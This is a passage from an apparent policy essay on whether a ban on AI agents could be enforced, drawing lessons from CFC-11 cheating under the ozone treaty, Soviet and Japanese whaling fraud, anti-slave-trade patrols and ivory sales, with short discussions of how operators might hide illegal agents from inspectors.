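Emissions began to rise in 2013, scientists reported the rise in 2018, and emissions declined in 2019. Over those years, the cheating added 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes of CFC-11 to the air. Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that this will delay the ozone layer's recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years worldwide and by up to about three years over Antarctica. New foam in eastern China may hold up to 112,000 tonnes more, which will leak out slowly.

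This delay was tolerable because ozone damage builds up gradually. Authorities could find the cheating after five years, stop it and still prevent most of the harm. Detection that slow would be useless against an AI agent that could cause a catastrophe by itself.

### An exemption that does more harm than the crime

The treaty lets factories make ozone-depleting chemicals without limit if they use them as feedstocks (raw materials for other products). Negotiators thought this was safe because the feedstock is converted into something else. Their experts assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak and that this use would decline.

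Both assumptions proved wrong. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimated typical leakage at 3.6 per cent and found that feedstock use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. At that leakage rate, ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine above the middle latitudes will return to their 1980 level in about 2073, compared with 2066 if leakage fell to 0.5 per cent. The delay is likely to be 6 to 11 years, far longer than the delay from the illegal CFC-11. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist who worked on the study, called feedstocks "a bug in the system" in MIT's *Regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery years*.

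Part of the growth comes from manufacturers replacing HFCs with gases that warm the climate less, some of which they make from carbon tetrachloride. EIA noted that factories produced more ozone-depleting substances by weight in 2024 than 30 years earlier, although much less now escapes into the air.

Scientists discovered the higher leakage by comparing reports with measurements. After 2010, tens of thousands of tonnes of carbon tetrachloride still entered the air each year, more than the assumed leakage and other known sources could explain. Researchers eventually raised their estimate of its leakage to 4.3 per cent.

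An exemption for AI safety research could grow in the same way if legislators based it on the small number of laboratories that need agents today. They could limit that growth by capping exempt use and reviewing it regularly, which the ozone treaty did not do for feedstocks.

### HFC smuggling and missing stations

The treaty's members agreed in 2016 to reduce HFCs as well, and smuggling followed. HFC prices in Europe rose steeply when the European Union tightened its limits in 2018, and illegal imports became a serious problem. Smugglers often use disposable cylinders, and they sell some of the gas online. At a meeting in 2025, several countries wanted a formal rule requiring exporters to check with the importing country before sending a shipment, because the present system is voluntary. Members discussed measures against illegal trade again in November 2026 but could not agree on any.

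Atmospheric measurements also disagree with what countries report about HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product in some chemical factories. Self-reported data can be unreliable, but the ozone treaty has the advantage that scientists can check them against measurements of the air. However, members responded to the HFC-23 discrepancy only by asking for more analysis and encouraging countries to share their measurements.

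Large parts of the world still have no nearby station. The Fund has approved $9.25 million for three new ones, which should open in late 2030 or 2031, more than a decade after the CFC-11 discovery. With an expected European grant, the money could pay for five or six. At the November meeting, members could not agree on arrangements for the countries that would host them.

The treaty's scientists review the state of the ozone layer every four years. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) is the page for the newest review. The review's executive summary is out, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

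### What trace would an AI agent leave?

CFC-11 was unusually easy to detect. Some of it always escapes, it stays in the air for decades, and the wind carries it across borders, so scientists in South Korea and Japan could measure Chinese emissions without permission to enter China. It has no natural source, and no country could legally make more of it for foam, so once scientists had ruled out old stocks as the source, extra CFC-11 was strong evidence of a violation.

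Running an AI agent uses electricity and produces heat. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips uses more than 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and the building and its cooling equipment are visible in satellite images. Power use can therefore reveal a large computing site, but not a small one, because a single chip may draw only about 700 watts, less than an electric kettle.

A data centre's heat does not show what its computers are doing, because legal AI services would use the same chips and produce the same heat. Nearly all the new CFC-11, by contrast, was illegal. Halon 2402, a fire-fighting chemical with both legal and illegal sources, is a better comparison. Its emissions have risen since 2015, and scientists traced much of the increase to Japan and the area around Vladivostok in Russia. The gas seems to come from old stocks rather than illegal production, but the measurements alone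 could not have shown this. An unexplained rise in a data centre's electricity use would be just as ambiguous.

An agent that deals with outsiders leaves more evidence. A sales agent would send messages, open accounts and spend money, and other companies would keep records of each. Investigators might notice that one salesperson appeared to hold hundreds of conversations at once, day and night. But legal automated services that follow fixed procedures could look much the same. An agent that works only on a company's own files may leave records only on that company's computers, where the company can delete them.

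Inspectors could still compare totals, as scientists did with CFC-11. Scientists found the excess because they knew roughly how much should have been in the air. Governments could compare the number of advanced chips factories make with the number owners declare, and look for any that are missing. That could expose hidden computing power, but it would not reveal an agent running on a declared chip whose owner claims to run only services.

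The undercover methods used against foam makers would also be only partly useful against AI agents. Investigators can pose as customers of people who sell access to illegal agents, as they did with CFC dealers in the 1990s, but that would not work against a firm that runs agents only for its own use. CFC-11 released in 2013 was still in the air when scientists looked for it, but an agent may finish its work in an afternoon, and the same computer can then go back to running legal services.

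## What happens when governments report on their own compliance, as in whaling?

For decades, whaling regulators relied on each whaling country to count its own catch, and the Soviet Union left almost 180,000 whales out of its reports. The regulators had no independent measurement like the air sampling that let scientists detect the CFC-11 violations without relying on China's reports.

### The 1946 whaling convention

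Fifteen countries signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in December 1946. They wanted to conserve enough whales to keep the industry going. The convention's members meet as the International Whaling Commission, which can limit catches, close areas and seasons, protect particular species and forbid killing whales below a certain length.

The negotiators also wanted every whaling country to join, so they avoided terms that might have kept one out. This left the convention with four weaknesses:

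- Each country reported its own catches, including the species, sex and length of every whale. Members had no procedure for reporting anyone else's violations.
- The inspectors on a whaling ship worked for the government whose fleet they inspected, and only that government could punish its whalers.
- A member that objected to a new rule within 90 days did not have to follow it.
- A government could issue permits to kill whales for scientific research, outside any catch limit, and could decide for itself how many.

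Members could also leave the commission. Around 1960, Norway and the Netherlands temporarily withdrew in a dispute over how to divide the Antarctic catch. The whaling countries then set their own limits. In the 1959–60 season they caught more than the previous limit allowed, although the commission's scientists agreed that fin whales were declining.

These rights existed because a country that can reject one rule may stay and obey the others, when it might otherwise never have joined. But the rights also meant that the commission could restrict a whaling country only as far as that country would accept.

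### The missing whales

Ivashchenko and Clapham (2014), in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, reconstructed the true Soviet catch from declassified industry reports and from interviews with former whalers and biologists. They estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them, or a third. Most of the unreported whales came from the Antarctic:

| Antarctic catch, 1946–86 | Declared | Killed |
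|---|---|---|
| Humpback whales | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right whales | 4 | 3,368 |
| Blue whales | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Minke whales | 17,079 | 49,905 |
| Sperm whales | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin whales | 52,931 | 44,960 |

In the Antarctic, the Soviet Union declared more fin whales than it killed. In the North Pacific, officials overstated catches of some legal species to hide illegal catches, according to Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell in *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*. The reason for the false Antarctic figures is less clear.

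Between 1959 and 1961, two Soviet fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks in the Antarctic. So few whales were left that shore stations in Australia and New Zealand had to close. Much smaller catches could also be disastrous. Soviet whalers reported killing 11 North Pacific right whales, but NOAA Fisheries, the American government's fisheries agency, now puts the number at 762. Those whales were less than half of one per cent of the total unreported Soviet catch, but earlier whalers had already made the species rare, and a later estimate put the population in the eastern North Pacific at about 30.

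### Production targets instead of profits

Soviet whaling was unusual among environmental crimes because profit did not drive it, according to Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century*. Planners in Moscow gave each fleet a production target without considering how many whales remained. Crews that met the target earned a bonus worth 25 to 60 per cent of their salary. The planners often made one year's output the next year's target, so crews had to kill more and more whales to keep their bonuses.

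It is uncertain whether the fleets made a profit. One historical study calculated that producing whale oil cost the Soviet Union 2.4 times as much as buying it. Ivashchenko and Clapham reject that comparison because it relied on the false catch figures and because the Soviet state set its own prices. Some internal reports describe the large fleets as profitable until the end of the 1960s. The state would have kept them at sea even at a loss, as long as they met their targets.

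The crews could earn a bonus and faced almost no risk of punishment. But the government wanted output for its own sake, so other countries could not have removed its motive by making whale oil less profitable.

Production targets also took precedence over the inspectors' decisions. In 1966 the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet killed 6,006 whales, 4,391 of them illegally, and still missed its target. Two years later, inspectors on the same fleet forbade the crews to hunt undersized sperm whales, but a senior official then told the inspectors by telegram to help the captains fulfil the plan. Later that season two more telegrams arrived together, one with an objection to the illegal catches and the other with a request for an extra 12,000 tonnes of raw products. The inspectors warned the captains so strictly that the fleet caught nothing for three days, but in the end the ministry put production first.

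These inspectors recorded the violations accurately and at first tried to stop them. They failed because they answered to the government that had set the target. A government that told its AI laboratories to stay ahead of a rival would put its inspectors in the same position.

### How false data changed the rules

False reports also led the commission to adopt a harmful rule. Male sperm whales grow much larger than females, so a minimum length of 11.6 metres protected most females. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed large numbers of undersized females but reported most of them as males, so other members believed that whalers were killing too many males. The commission lowered the minimum length to 9.2 metres to shift hunting towards females, although females were already severely depleted.

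A regulator that knows it is missing data can allow for that, for example by setting a lower catch limit. But the commission's figures looked complete and were misleading.

### What other countries suspected

Many people in the industry suspected the Soviet Union of breaking the rules. In the 1950s a British whaling businessman, H. K. Salvesen, tried to organise a boycott of a commission meeting in Moscow. Foreign whalers saw Soviet ships hunting before the season opened and after it closed, and Soviet officials said the crews were training their harpooners. The Soviet Union agreed to take only 20 per cent of the Antarctic catch, which two fleets could have caught, while doubling its fleets there from two to four.

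The Soviet figures also looked wrong. In the early 1960s the commission asked three independent scientists to assess the Antarctic stocks. Other countries' data showed whalers catching fewer and smaller whales for the same effort as the years passed. The Soviet data did not show this decline, so the scientists ignored most of it. One of the three, Sidney Holt, recalled a Soviet captain advising him not to waste much time on the numbers.

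There was also physical evidence of misreporting, from the numbered metal tags that researchers used to shoot into whales to mark them. Soviet fleets returned two tags from humpbacks but claimed to have found them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. A scientist published this in 1965 without naming the country, and nobody followed it up.

Other members also had a political reason to keep quiet about Soviet cheating. At meetings in Norway in 1960, people in the whaling industry accused Soviet delegates of voting for strict limits because only their competitors would obey them. Norway did not repeat the accusation at the commission because it feared the Soviet Union would leave. The right to leave thus protected the Soviet Union even while it remained a member. Ivashchenko and Clapham think that other countries knew about the cheating but had little idea of its scale.

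### Seventeen years without observers

Norway first proposed putting international observers on whaling ships in the mid-1950s. The Soviet Union resisted, and a secret Soviet report from the early 1960s shows why. It cites a finding that 60 per cent of the whales Soviet fleets killed in the Antarctic were taken in violation of the rules. With observers on board, the fleets would have lost more than half their catch.

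Soviet delegates delayed the observer scheme without ever rejecting it outright. They declined to discuss it while Norway and the Netherlands were outside the convention. When those countries rejoined, the delegates wanted to wait until everyone had ratified an agreement on catch shares. They also asked that only observers from communist countries board Soviet ships, then demanded a larger share of the catch, and later insisted that any scheme also cover shore stations. Each condition could sound reasonable by itself. Japan often helped delay the scheme, which did not begin until 1972.

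Large-scale Soviet fraud stopped that year, but some cheating continued. By agreement, Japan and the Soviet Union placed observers on each other's fleets. Japan was buying Soviet whale meat at the time, and some Japanese observers knew about illegal catches and kept quiet.

Crews could also deceive an honest observer. According to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*, hunters who had killed a protected whale would radio the factory ship, where the crew had to distract the observer for only about half an hour while they cut up the carcass. Soviet whalers illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the scheme's first year. A company could delete a forbidden AI agent in much less than half an hour.

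### Japan's improbable whales

Japan also falsified its records, as the true Soviet figures helped to show. In *Stretching the truth* (2016), Clapham and Ivashchenko compared the lengths of sperm whales that the two countries caught in the same southern waters. Between 1960 and 1971, one Soviet fleet killed 5,536 females, of which only 2.8 per cent reached the legal minimum of 11.6 metres, according to its secret records. Japan reported killing 5,799 females and claimed that 98.1 per cent were of legal length. It reported lengths between 11.6 and 12 metres for 88.5 per cent of them, an impossibly narrow range for a wild population.

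After observers came aboard in 1972, the share of females in Japan's catch recorded at or above the old legal length fell to 9.1 per cent. Clapham and Ivashchenko took this as further evidence of earlier cheating, since observers made false measurements much harder. But a lower size limit also took effect in 1972, so whalers no longer had a reason to record a 10-metre whale as 11.6 metres. The sudden change confirms that the old lengths were false, but not how much of the improvement came from the observers and how much from the lower limit.

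The comparison covers only whale lengths, and Clapham and Ivashchenko could not tell whether Japan's factory fleets also underreported the number of whales they caught. Retired staff and biologists have revealed false catch numbers at Japanese shore stations, but nobody has produced similar records from the factory ships.

### The scientists who kept the records

In November 1993, Russian President Boris Yeltsin's science adviser, Alexei Yablokov, told a conference in Texas about the Soviet whale catches. The foreword to Berzin's *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* (2008), a memoir by a biologist who sailed with the fleets, calls the speech "a national confession". Several Soviet biologists had taken personal risks to preserve the true data. One of them, Dmitry Tormosov, hid catch records in his basement for decades (Yirka, 2016, *Study suggests Japan falsified catch lengths of sperm whales*).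 They cover more than 51,000 whales. Other researchers later found inspection and production reports in Russian archives.

The truth about the Soviet Union's illegal catches came out only after the state collapsed, 45 years after the catches began and 21 years after the worst of them ended. By then, supporters of the illegal whaling had destroyed many records. Insiders can provide evidence that outsiders cannot collect, but a government can keep them silent for decades by threatening them.

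Outsiders can test whale meat to check compliance. Geneticists who bought meat in Japanese and Korean shops repeatedly found species that nobody could legally sell. Norway and Japan keep DNA records of the whales they kill legally. These records would make such tests more powerful, but Ivashchenko and Clapham reported that neither country let independent experts check them.

### The moratorium and its exits

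By the early 1980s many countries without whaling fleets had joined the commission. In 1982 it voted, by 25 to 7, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. This moratorium on commercial whaling is still in force. The whaling countries found three legal ways around it.

Norway objected within the 90 days, so the moratorium has never bound it. It stopped commercial hunting for several years, then resumed in 1993. The Soviet Union also objected but ended its whaling in 1987 because few whales remained and its last fleet was expensive to run. Russia has kept the objection and could legally start again.

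Iceland missed its chance to object. It left the commission in 1992, then rejoined in 2002 with a reservation, a statement that it did not accept the moratorium. Several members protested that a country should not be able to leave a treaty and rejoin without accepting a rule it dislikes, but the commission accepted Iceland's return by a single vote. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

Japan objected at first, and the commission's rules could not make it withdraw the objection. It did so after the United States threatened to shut Japanese boats out of American fishing grounds. In 1987 Japan began hunting under the permits for scientific research, and it sold the meat. The Soviet Union had used the same permits earlier and published no research from the whales it killed.

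### A court's test for scientific whaling

Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice in 2010 over its Antarctic research programme. Japan could grant permits, but the two countries disagreed about who could judge whether a hunt was scientific. In its 2014 judgment, the court asked first whether the programme involved scientific research, and then whether the killing was "for purposes of" that research. To meet the second requirement, the programme's design and conduct had to be reasonable in relation to its stated aims.

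To apply this test, the judges compared the programme with its own plan, and did not have to decide what Japanese officials privately intended. Japan had said that it needed about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. It killed no humpbacks, very few fin whales and, in one season, only 103 minkes, yet it did not revise its aims. The judges also found that Japan had given little thought to methods that would not kill whales, and had produced few scientific results. They accepted that the programme involved research and that selling the meat did not by itself make the permits illegal, but they ruled against the permits by 12 votes to 4.

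The same test could help police an exemption for AI safety research. Reviewers could ask whether a laboratory runs more agents than its experiments need, and whether it changes its plans when it runs far fewer than planned. But the whaling case took four years, and by the time it ended, Japan had been hunting under research permits for more than 25 years.

Japan obeyed the judgment and killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. It then started a new programme with a quota of 333 minkes a year, and declared that the court could no longer hear disputes about Japan's use of marine life. In 2018 the commission rejected a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. Japan left the commission in June 2019 and resumed commercial hunting the next day.

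After leaving the convention, Japan could no longer use the research permits that had been its pretext for hunting in the Antarctic, and it now hunts only in its own waters. Leaving also unexpectedly cut its yearly catch from about 600 whales to about 300.

### Whaling in 2026

Norway, Iceland and Japan are the only countries that still allow commercial whaling, and none has much of a market for the meat. Norwegian whalers killed 418 of the 1,641 minkes their quota allowed this year, according to ČTK's *Norští rybáři ulovili za letošní sezonu 418 plejtváků malých* (2026). The Norwegian government sets that quota itself, so the moratorium cannot explain why whalers left three quarters of it unused.

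*The return of whale hunting in Iceland stirs public debate* (Hivert, 2026) reports that Hvalur, Iceland's last active whaling company, did not hunt in 2024 or 2025 because it lacked buyers. This summer it killed 93 of the 150 fin whales it was permitted. *Hvalveiðum sumarsins er lokið* (Skessuhorn, 2026) attributes the shortfall to bad weather, which kept the boats in harbour for 25 days, and to the permit, which reserved 34 of the whales for waters too far from the whaling station.

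Iceland's government plans to submit a bill in February that could ban whaling permanently. Kristján Loftsson, who heads the whaling company Hvalur, expects the bill to fail, as earlier ones did (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2026, *Iceland's Last Whaling Company Shrugs Off Threat Of Permanent Ban*). In a poll published in June, 41 per cent of Icelanders opposed whaling and a third supported it.

Japan's whaling company is trying to revive demand. In August it brought its factory ship to the port of Hakata to encourage local people to eat more whale (Fukuoka Now, *Whaling Mother Ship Makes Hakata Port Debut*, 2026). Japanese people ate more than 200,000 tonnes of whale meat a year in the early 1960s and now eat roughly a hundredth of that.

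### How much did the ban achieve?

One can call the moratorium a failure, because every country determined to keep whaling found a legal way to do so, or a success, because whalers now kill far fewer whales. According to Inverse, they killed 91,783 worldwide in 1964, the highest total on record. If Japan's catch this year is close to its recent average, the three remaining countries will have killed about 800, or 99 per cent fewer. Indigenous peoples kill a few hundred more in hunts that the commission permits.

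More than four fifths of that fall came before the moratorium. By the early 1980s the world catch was down to between 10,000 and 15,000 whales a year. Whalers had killed so many of the large species that hunting them was no longer profitable, and Britain, the Netherlands and Norway gave up their Antarctic fleets during the 1960s. The commission cut its catch limits steeply from 1963, mainly because the whales were disappearing. Demand also shrank as manufacturers replaced whale oil with vegetable oils and Japanese families could afford other meat.

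Antarctic minkes are a better test of the moratorium, because depletion cannot explain the fall in catches. Minkes are small, so whalers had mostly ignored them until the larger species ran out, and several hundred thousand were still alive in the 1980s. Soviet and Japanese fleets were killing roughly 7,000 a year. Once the moratorium took hold, Japan killed about 300 a year under research permits and the Soviet Union none. The Soviet fleet might have stopped soon anyway because of its costs. But Japan still had ships, customers and plenty of minkes, so the moratorium probably caused much of the fall in its catch.

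The unfilled quotas suggest that weak demand now limits whaling more than the law does, and that catches might not rise much if the moratorium ended. But the ban may have helped weaken demand. A separate treaty on endangered species stops most countries from importing whale products, and a generation of Japanese consumers has grown up with little whale meat in the shops. The effects of the ban and of weak demand are hard to separate, because nobody can observe how much whale meat people would eat today if whaling had stayed legal.

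Whaling depleted whale stocks, so each year of cheating made the next year's hunt less rewarding. A ban on AI agents would have no such check on cheating, because running an agent does not use up the model and a secret operator could copy it at almost no cost.

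## Has a ban ever ended a very profitable trade?

The end of the Atlantic slave trade shows that a ban can stop a trade that is still very profitable. Planters in Brazil and Cuba kept buying enslaved Africans for as long as traders could deliver them. By contrast, whales were already scarce when the moratorium on whaling came, and the makers of CFCs had good substitutes to sell. About 609,000 captives reached the Americas in the first decade of the nineteenth century, but by the late 1860s only a few hundred a year did. In *Economic Growth and the Ending of the Transatlantic Slave Trade*, the historian David Eltis argued that Britain led the effort to end the trade just as it was becoming important to the world economy. Ending it took sixty years, and the ban was failing for most of that time.

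### Britain abolishes its own trade

British ships carried 52 per cent of the captives taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805. Abolitionists had campaigned against this trade since the 1780s with little success in Parliament. In 1806, as Martinez recounts in *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law*, they changed tactics and backed a bill that forbade British traders to supply captives to the colonies of France and its allies, with whom Britain was at war. Parliament passed it as a security measure. A year later the abolitionists won a complete ban on British slave trading and on bringing slaves into British colonies.

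The trade under the British flag soon shrank, but foreign traders took it over. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that the traffic averaged 525,000 captives a decade from 1811 to 1850, only about a seventh less than in the decade of the ban. British planters in the Caribbean had fought the ban harder than anyone. Once they could no longer buy new captives but their foreign competitors still could, they wanted the navy to stop the foreign trade too.

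Slavery itself stayed legal in British colonies until the 1830s, so the ban also made people already enslaved more valuable to their owners. In the Cape Colony, now part of South Africa, slave prices rose and households kept accumulating slaves for decades. Martins (2026), in *Capital and Coercion*, attributes this to the slaves' value as financial assets rather than to a need for labour.

### Patrols, treaties and mixed courts

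During the Napoleonic Wars, the Royal Navy could search neutral ships for contraband, and it used this right to seize slave ships. In peacetime, international law protected foreign merchant ships from search, so Britain had to persuade other governments, one by one, to sign treaties that let its navy stop their ships.

From 1819, many of the captured ships went before "mixed courts", in which a British judge sat with a judge from the ship's country. If the judges condemned the ship, they freed the captives. The courts heard more than 600 cases and freed nearly 80,000 people, most of them in Sierra Leone. In Cuba and Brazil, private owners and officials kept many of the freed people in forced "apprenticeships" that were effectively slavery.

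Under the early treaties, the navy could not seize a ship waiting off the African coast with shackles and extra water casks until captives were loaded. Spain agreed in 1835 to an "equipment clause", which made the fittings themselves grounds for seizure. The mixed courts eventually condemned at least 225 ships that had no captives on board. An agent ban could similarly outlaw specialised preparations for running agents, but suspicious software would be harder to recognise than the slavers' equipment was.

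Slavers also escaped by changing flags. The United States had banned the trade in 1807 but refused to let the British search its ships. Some slavers sailed to Africa under the American flag, which kept the British away. They switched to another flag once the captives were aboard, because American law then became the greater danger. France allowed searches from 1831, then withdrew its consent in 1845 after a public outcry.

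### One ship in five

Martinez reports that Eltis calculated that the authorities intercepted and condemned about one slave ship in five, while another historian put the figure at one in four. The rate varied a good deal. In 1835, 39 per cent of known voyages ended in the mixed courts, although this figure is probably too high because historians know about many voyages only from court records.

A one-in-five chance of detection was not enough to stop the trade. As in the earlier price example, it raised the cost of each successful voyage by only a quarter, even if traders lost everything invested in a captured ship. A trader whose successful voyages brought in twice what they cost could lose nearly half of all voyages and still make a profit. Investors also bought shares in several voyages so one capture would not ruin them.

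Traders had little to fear beyond losing the ship. The mixed courts could not punish crews, and courts in the traders' own countries routinely acquitted them. The United States made slave trading a capital crime in 1820, but although its prosecutors charged more than 100 people between 1837 and 1862, only one was executed. In the price formula, *F* was close to zero for most traders, so nearly all deterrence had to come from seizures.

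Slave prices in the Americas rose during the campaign, as one would expect if patrols made the voyage more expensive, but prices in Africa rose too. *British Abolition and its Impact on Slave Prices Along the Atlantic Coast* (Lovejoy and Richardson, 1995) found that real prices in West Africa fell sharply after Britain left the trade in 1807, then rose strongly from 1820. If patrols had been the main influence, traders would have bought fewer captives and prices in Africa should have stayed low. The rise suggests that growing demand from the plantations outweighed the effect of the patrols.

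Little evidence on profits survives, because people in the illegal slave trade systematically destroyed their records. In *‘No commercial activity leaves greater benefit’*, Sanjuan-Marroquin and Rodrigo-Alharilla (2023) located the accounts of just 17 expeditions that supplied Cuba. The patrols clearly hurt the trade at times. One British captain captured forty vessels between 1840 and 1842, and later boarded a merchant ship on which slave traders were going home to Rio with their families because the business no longer paid.

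### What the campaign cost Britain

At its peak around 1850, the campaign occupied more than 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's fleet, according to new archival research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). Older estimates for the 1840s range from a sixth to a quarter of the fleet. About 5,000 British sailors, soldiers and officials died, mostly of disease, according to Kaufmann and Pape, who drew on the work of Phillip LeVeen, an economic historian of the patrols.

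Kaufmann and Pape put the whole economic cost at about 1.8 per cent of Britain's national income a year from 1808 to 1867. This figure includes both government spending and lost business. The ships, diplomats and courts cost only 0.05 per cent of national income, and compensation to slave owners after 1833 another 0.09 per cent. More than half of the total came from two losses of about 0.55 per cent each: the slave trade itself, including the goods British firms sold to slavers, and exports to the British West Indies, whose economies declined. Britain also lost shipping business and customs revenue, and its consumers paid more for sugar.

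The total combines the cost of banning the trade with the cost of freeing the slaves in British colonies. It would also be lower if merchants found other profitable uses for their ships and money. But even if the true total was half as large, policing made up only about a twentieth of it, and the rest came from giving up something lucrative. In the earlier example of a country with an output of $5 trillion, obeying an agent ban meant forgoing 1 per cent of output a year. Britain may have given up nearly twice that share each year for sixty years, with little help from other countries.

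Material interest cannot easily explain why it did so. Kaufmann and Pape give most of the credit to Protestants outside the established Church, who saw slavery as part of a national corruption that God would punish. The three largest of these denominations made up only about 3.5 per cent of English adults in 1807, but the two main parties were so evenly matched that such a committed minority could often be decisive. In 1850 a motion to withdraw from the treaties and bring the patrols home failed by 232 votes to 154. Gwee and Tan found that principle mattered more than economic interest in how members of Parliament voted on such motions.

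### Brazil and Cuba close their markets

Brazil outlawed the slave trade in 1830, but its officials let slave ships land. The traffic grew in the late 1840s, even though Britain's Parliament had authorised the British navy to seize Brazilian slave ships without Brazil's consent. Britain was partly to blame for the growth, because in 1846 it stopped taxing foreign sugar more heavily than its own. This made slave-grown sugar more profitable and increased the demand for captives.

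In 1850 British warships began attacking slave ships inside Brazilian harbours and exchanged fire with a fort. Brazil could not risk a war with Britain. In September it passed a new law against the slave trade, and this time enforced it. The number of captives brought into the country fell from more than 30,000 in 1850 to 5,000 in 1851, and to none in 1853. The schooner *Mary E. Smith*, which slave traders had fitted out in Boston, sailed in 1855. When it reached Brazil with 400 captives, its crew could find nowhere to land them, and a Brazilian warship captured it.

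Enforcement on land worked because slave ships, which could disappear in the Atlantic, had to unload on a coast where officials could watch the landing places and markets. It did not depend on planters losing interest in slave labor, since slavery remained legal in Brazil until 1888.

Historians disagree about how much of this was due to force. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80 per cent of the trade. The timing in Brazil supports them, because the government had ignored its own ban for twenty years, then acted within months of the attacks on its ports. Martinez points out that Brazilian opinion had also been turning against the trade, so the government could present the new law as its own decision. She concludes that neither force nor law would have been enough alone.

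Force contributed less in Cuba, where the trade stopped in 1867. Britain feared that an attack there would give the United States an excuse to annex the island, and by 1860 it was doing very little to stop Cuban imports. In 1862, during its civil war, the United States accepted searches and mixed courts, partly to keep Britain from helping the Confederacy. Slavers could then no longer avoid searches by flying the American flag. Sugar prices also fell, Spanish officials enforced the law more strictly, and many people in Cuba came to expect that slavery itself would soon end.

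The history fits Nadelmann's condition that a prohibition regime must bring unwilling states into line. Britain could force Portugal and Brazil to comply because it was far stronger than either, but it backed down when the United States and France objected to searches of their ships. A ban on AI agents would need the consent of the most powerful states from the beginning, since no outside force could close their markets.

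### An experiment with legal ivory

Ivory shows what can happen when governments relax a ban on a valuable good. In 1989 the members of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, banned the international ivory trade to protect African elephants. Poaching slowed for several years, then increased in the mid-1990s, perhaps because Asian buyers were growing richer. Some economists proposed that African governments sell the tusks of elephants that had died naturally, so that legal ivory would drive out poached ivory.

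CITES allowed one sale of ivory to Japan in 1999, but nobody was collecting the data needed to measure its effect. The treaty's members then set up a monitoring programme at 79 sites in Africa and Asia, where field staff record how many of the dead elephants they find were killed illegally. In a second sale in 2008, China bought 62 tonnes of ivory and Japan bought 45.

Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, explained why the result was hard to predict. Legal sales take customers away from poachers, which lowers the illegal price. Poachers then supply less, but some of the remaining customers buy more. If legal sellers offer a quantity *Q*, illegal sales fall by

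*Q* × *s*/(*s* + *d*)

where *s* is how much illegal supply shrinks when the price falls by a dollar, and *d* is how much illegal demand grows. If the two responses are equal, 100 kilograms of legal ivory displaces only 50 kilograms of poached ivory. Legal sales can also help poachers in two ways. Ivory may become respectable again, which attracts new buyers, and smugglers can pass off poached tusks as legal ones, much as a firm could pass off an illegal agent as a permitted service.

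In practice the second group of effects seems to have been larger. Hsiang and Sekar found that the share of carcasses killed illegally jumped by about 66 per cent when CITES announced the sale, and that smuggling out of Africa rose by about 71 per cent. They found no similar jump in natural elephant deaths, in the poaching of other species or in Chinese purchases of other precious materials, so a general rise in Chinese wealth is a less likely explanation.

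Fiona Underwood, a statistician who had helped develop the analysis of the monitoring data, objected that Hsiang and Sekar gave a site with a handful of carcasses as much weight as one with a hundred, though the percentage at a small site can vary widely by chance. They replied that the jump remained when they weighted the sites differently. A more basic problem is that the study rests on a single event, with only about five years of data before it, so anything else that changed poaching in 2008 could look like an effect of the sale. The evidence is good enough to show that a legal supply cannot be relied on to shrink an illegal one, but the size of the jump is much less certain.

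### China shuts its ivory shops

In 2015 China promised to end its domestic ivory trade, and it closed the last licensed factories and shops at the end of 2017. Lucy Vigne and Esmond Martin, who surveyed Chinese dealers for the charity Save the Elephants, found that the wholesale price of raw ivory fell from $2,100 a kilogram in early 2014 to $730 in early 2017.

A ban that only restricted supply would have raised the black-market price, so the fall in price suggests that demand weakened. Dealers had little reason to stock up on a product they would soon be unable to sell openly. But the price dropped by almost two thirds before the shops closed, and the drop began before China promised the ban. Slower economic growth and a campaign against corruption, which made ivory a risky gift for officials, probably contributed. The poaching index for Africa had also been falling since 2011.

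The ivory trade has shrunk but has not ended. Japan still has a legal domestic market, and dealers in countries such as Laos and Vietnam have sold to Chinese visitors. Southern African governments with large stockpiles still ask for new sales. CITES members rejected a request from Namibia at their conference in Samarkand in late 2025, so the international ban remains in place in 2026.

### The bans nobody notices

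Histories of prohibition are likely to overrepresent failed bans. A failed ban leaves smugglers, trials and seizure statistics for historians to study, while a ban that stops a technology before anyone builds it may leave no record. Suppose governments ban 20 goods, of which ten develop black markets and ten never reach buyers. A historian who studies only black markets would find only failures, even though half the bans worked.

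Counting all ten missing goods as successes would be a mistake too. If five of them would have failed commercially without a ban, only 15 bans had something to prevent, and five of those, or a third, made a difference. Some apparent successes may also be undiscovered failures, as Soviet whaling was until 1993.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has tried to find the missing cases. It looks for "resisted technological temptations", meaning technologies that people had strong reasons to develop or use but held back from. Its founder, Katja Grace, listed many candidates in the 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. They differ greatly in how much money anyone stood to make:

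| Technology | Who would have profited | How widely people held back |
|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | A few clinics | Almost everywhere |
| Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight | Hardly anyone, though the public benefit might be huge | Almost everywhere |
| Genetically modified crops | Seed companies and farmers | Much of Europe, but not the Americas |
| Nuclear power | Electricity companies and their customers | Some countries, while others kept building |
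| Fracking for oil and gas | Energy companies and landowners | France and some other places, but not most of the United States |

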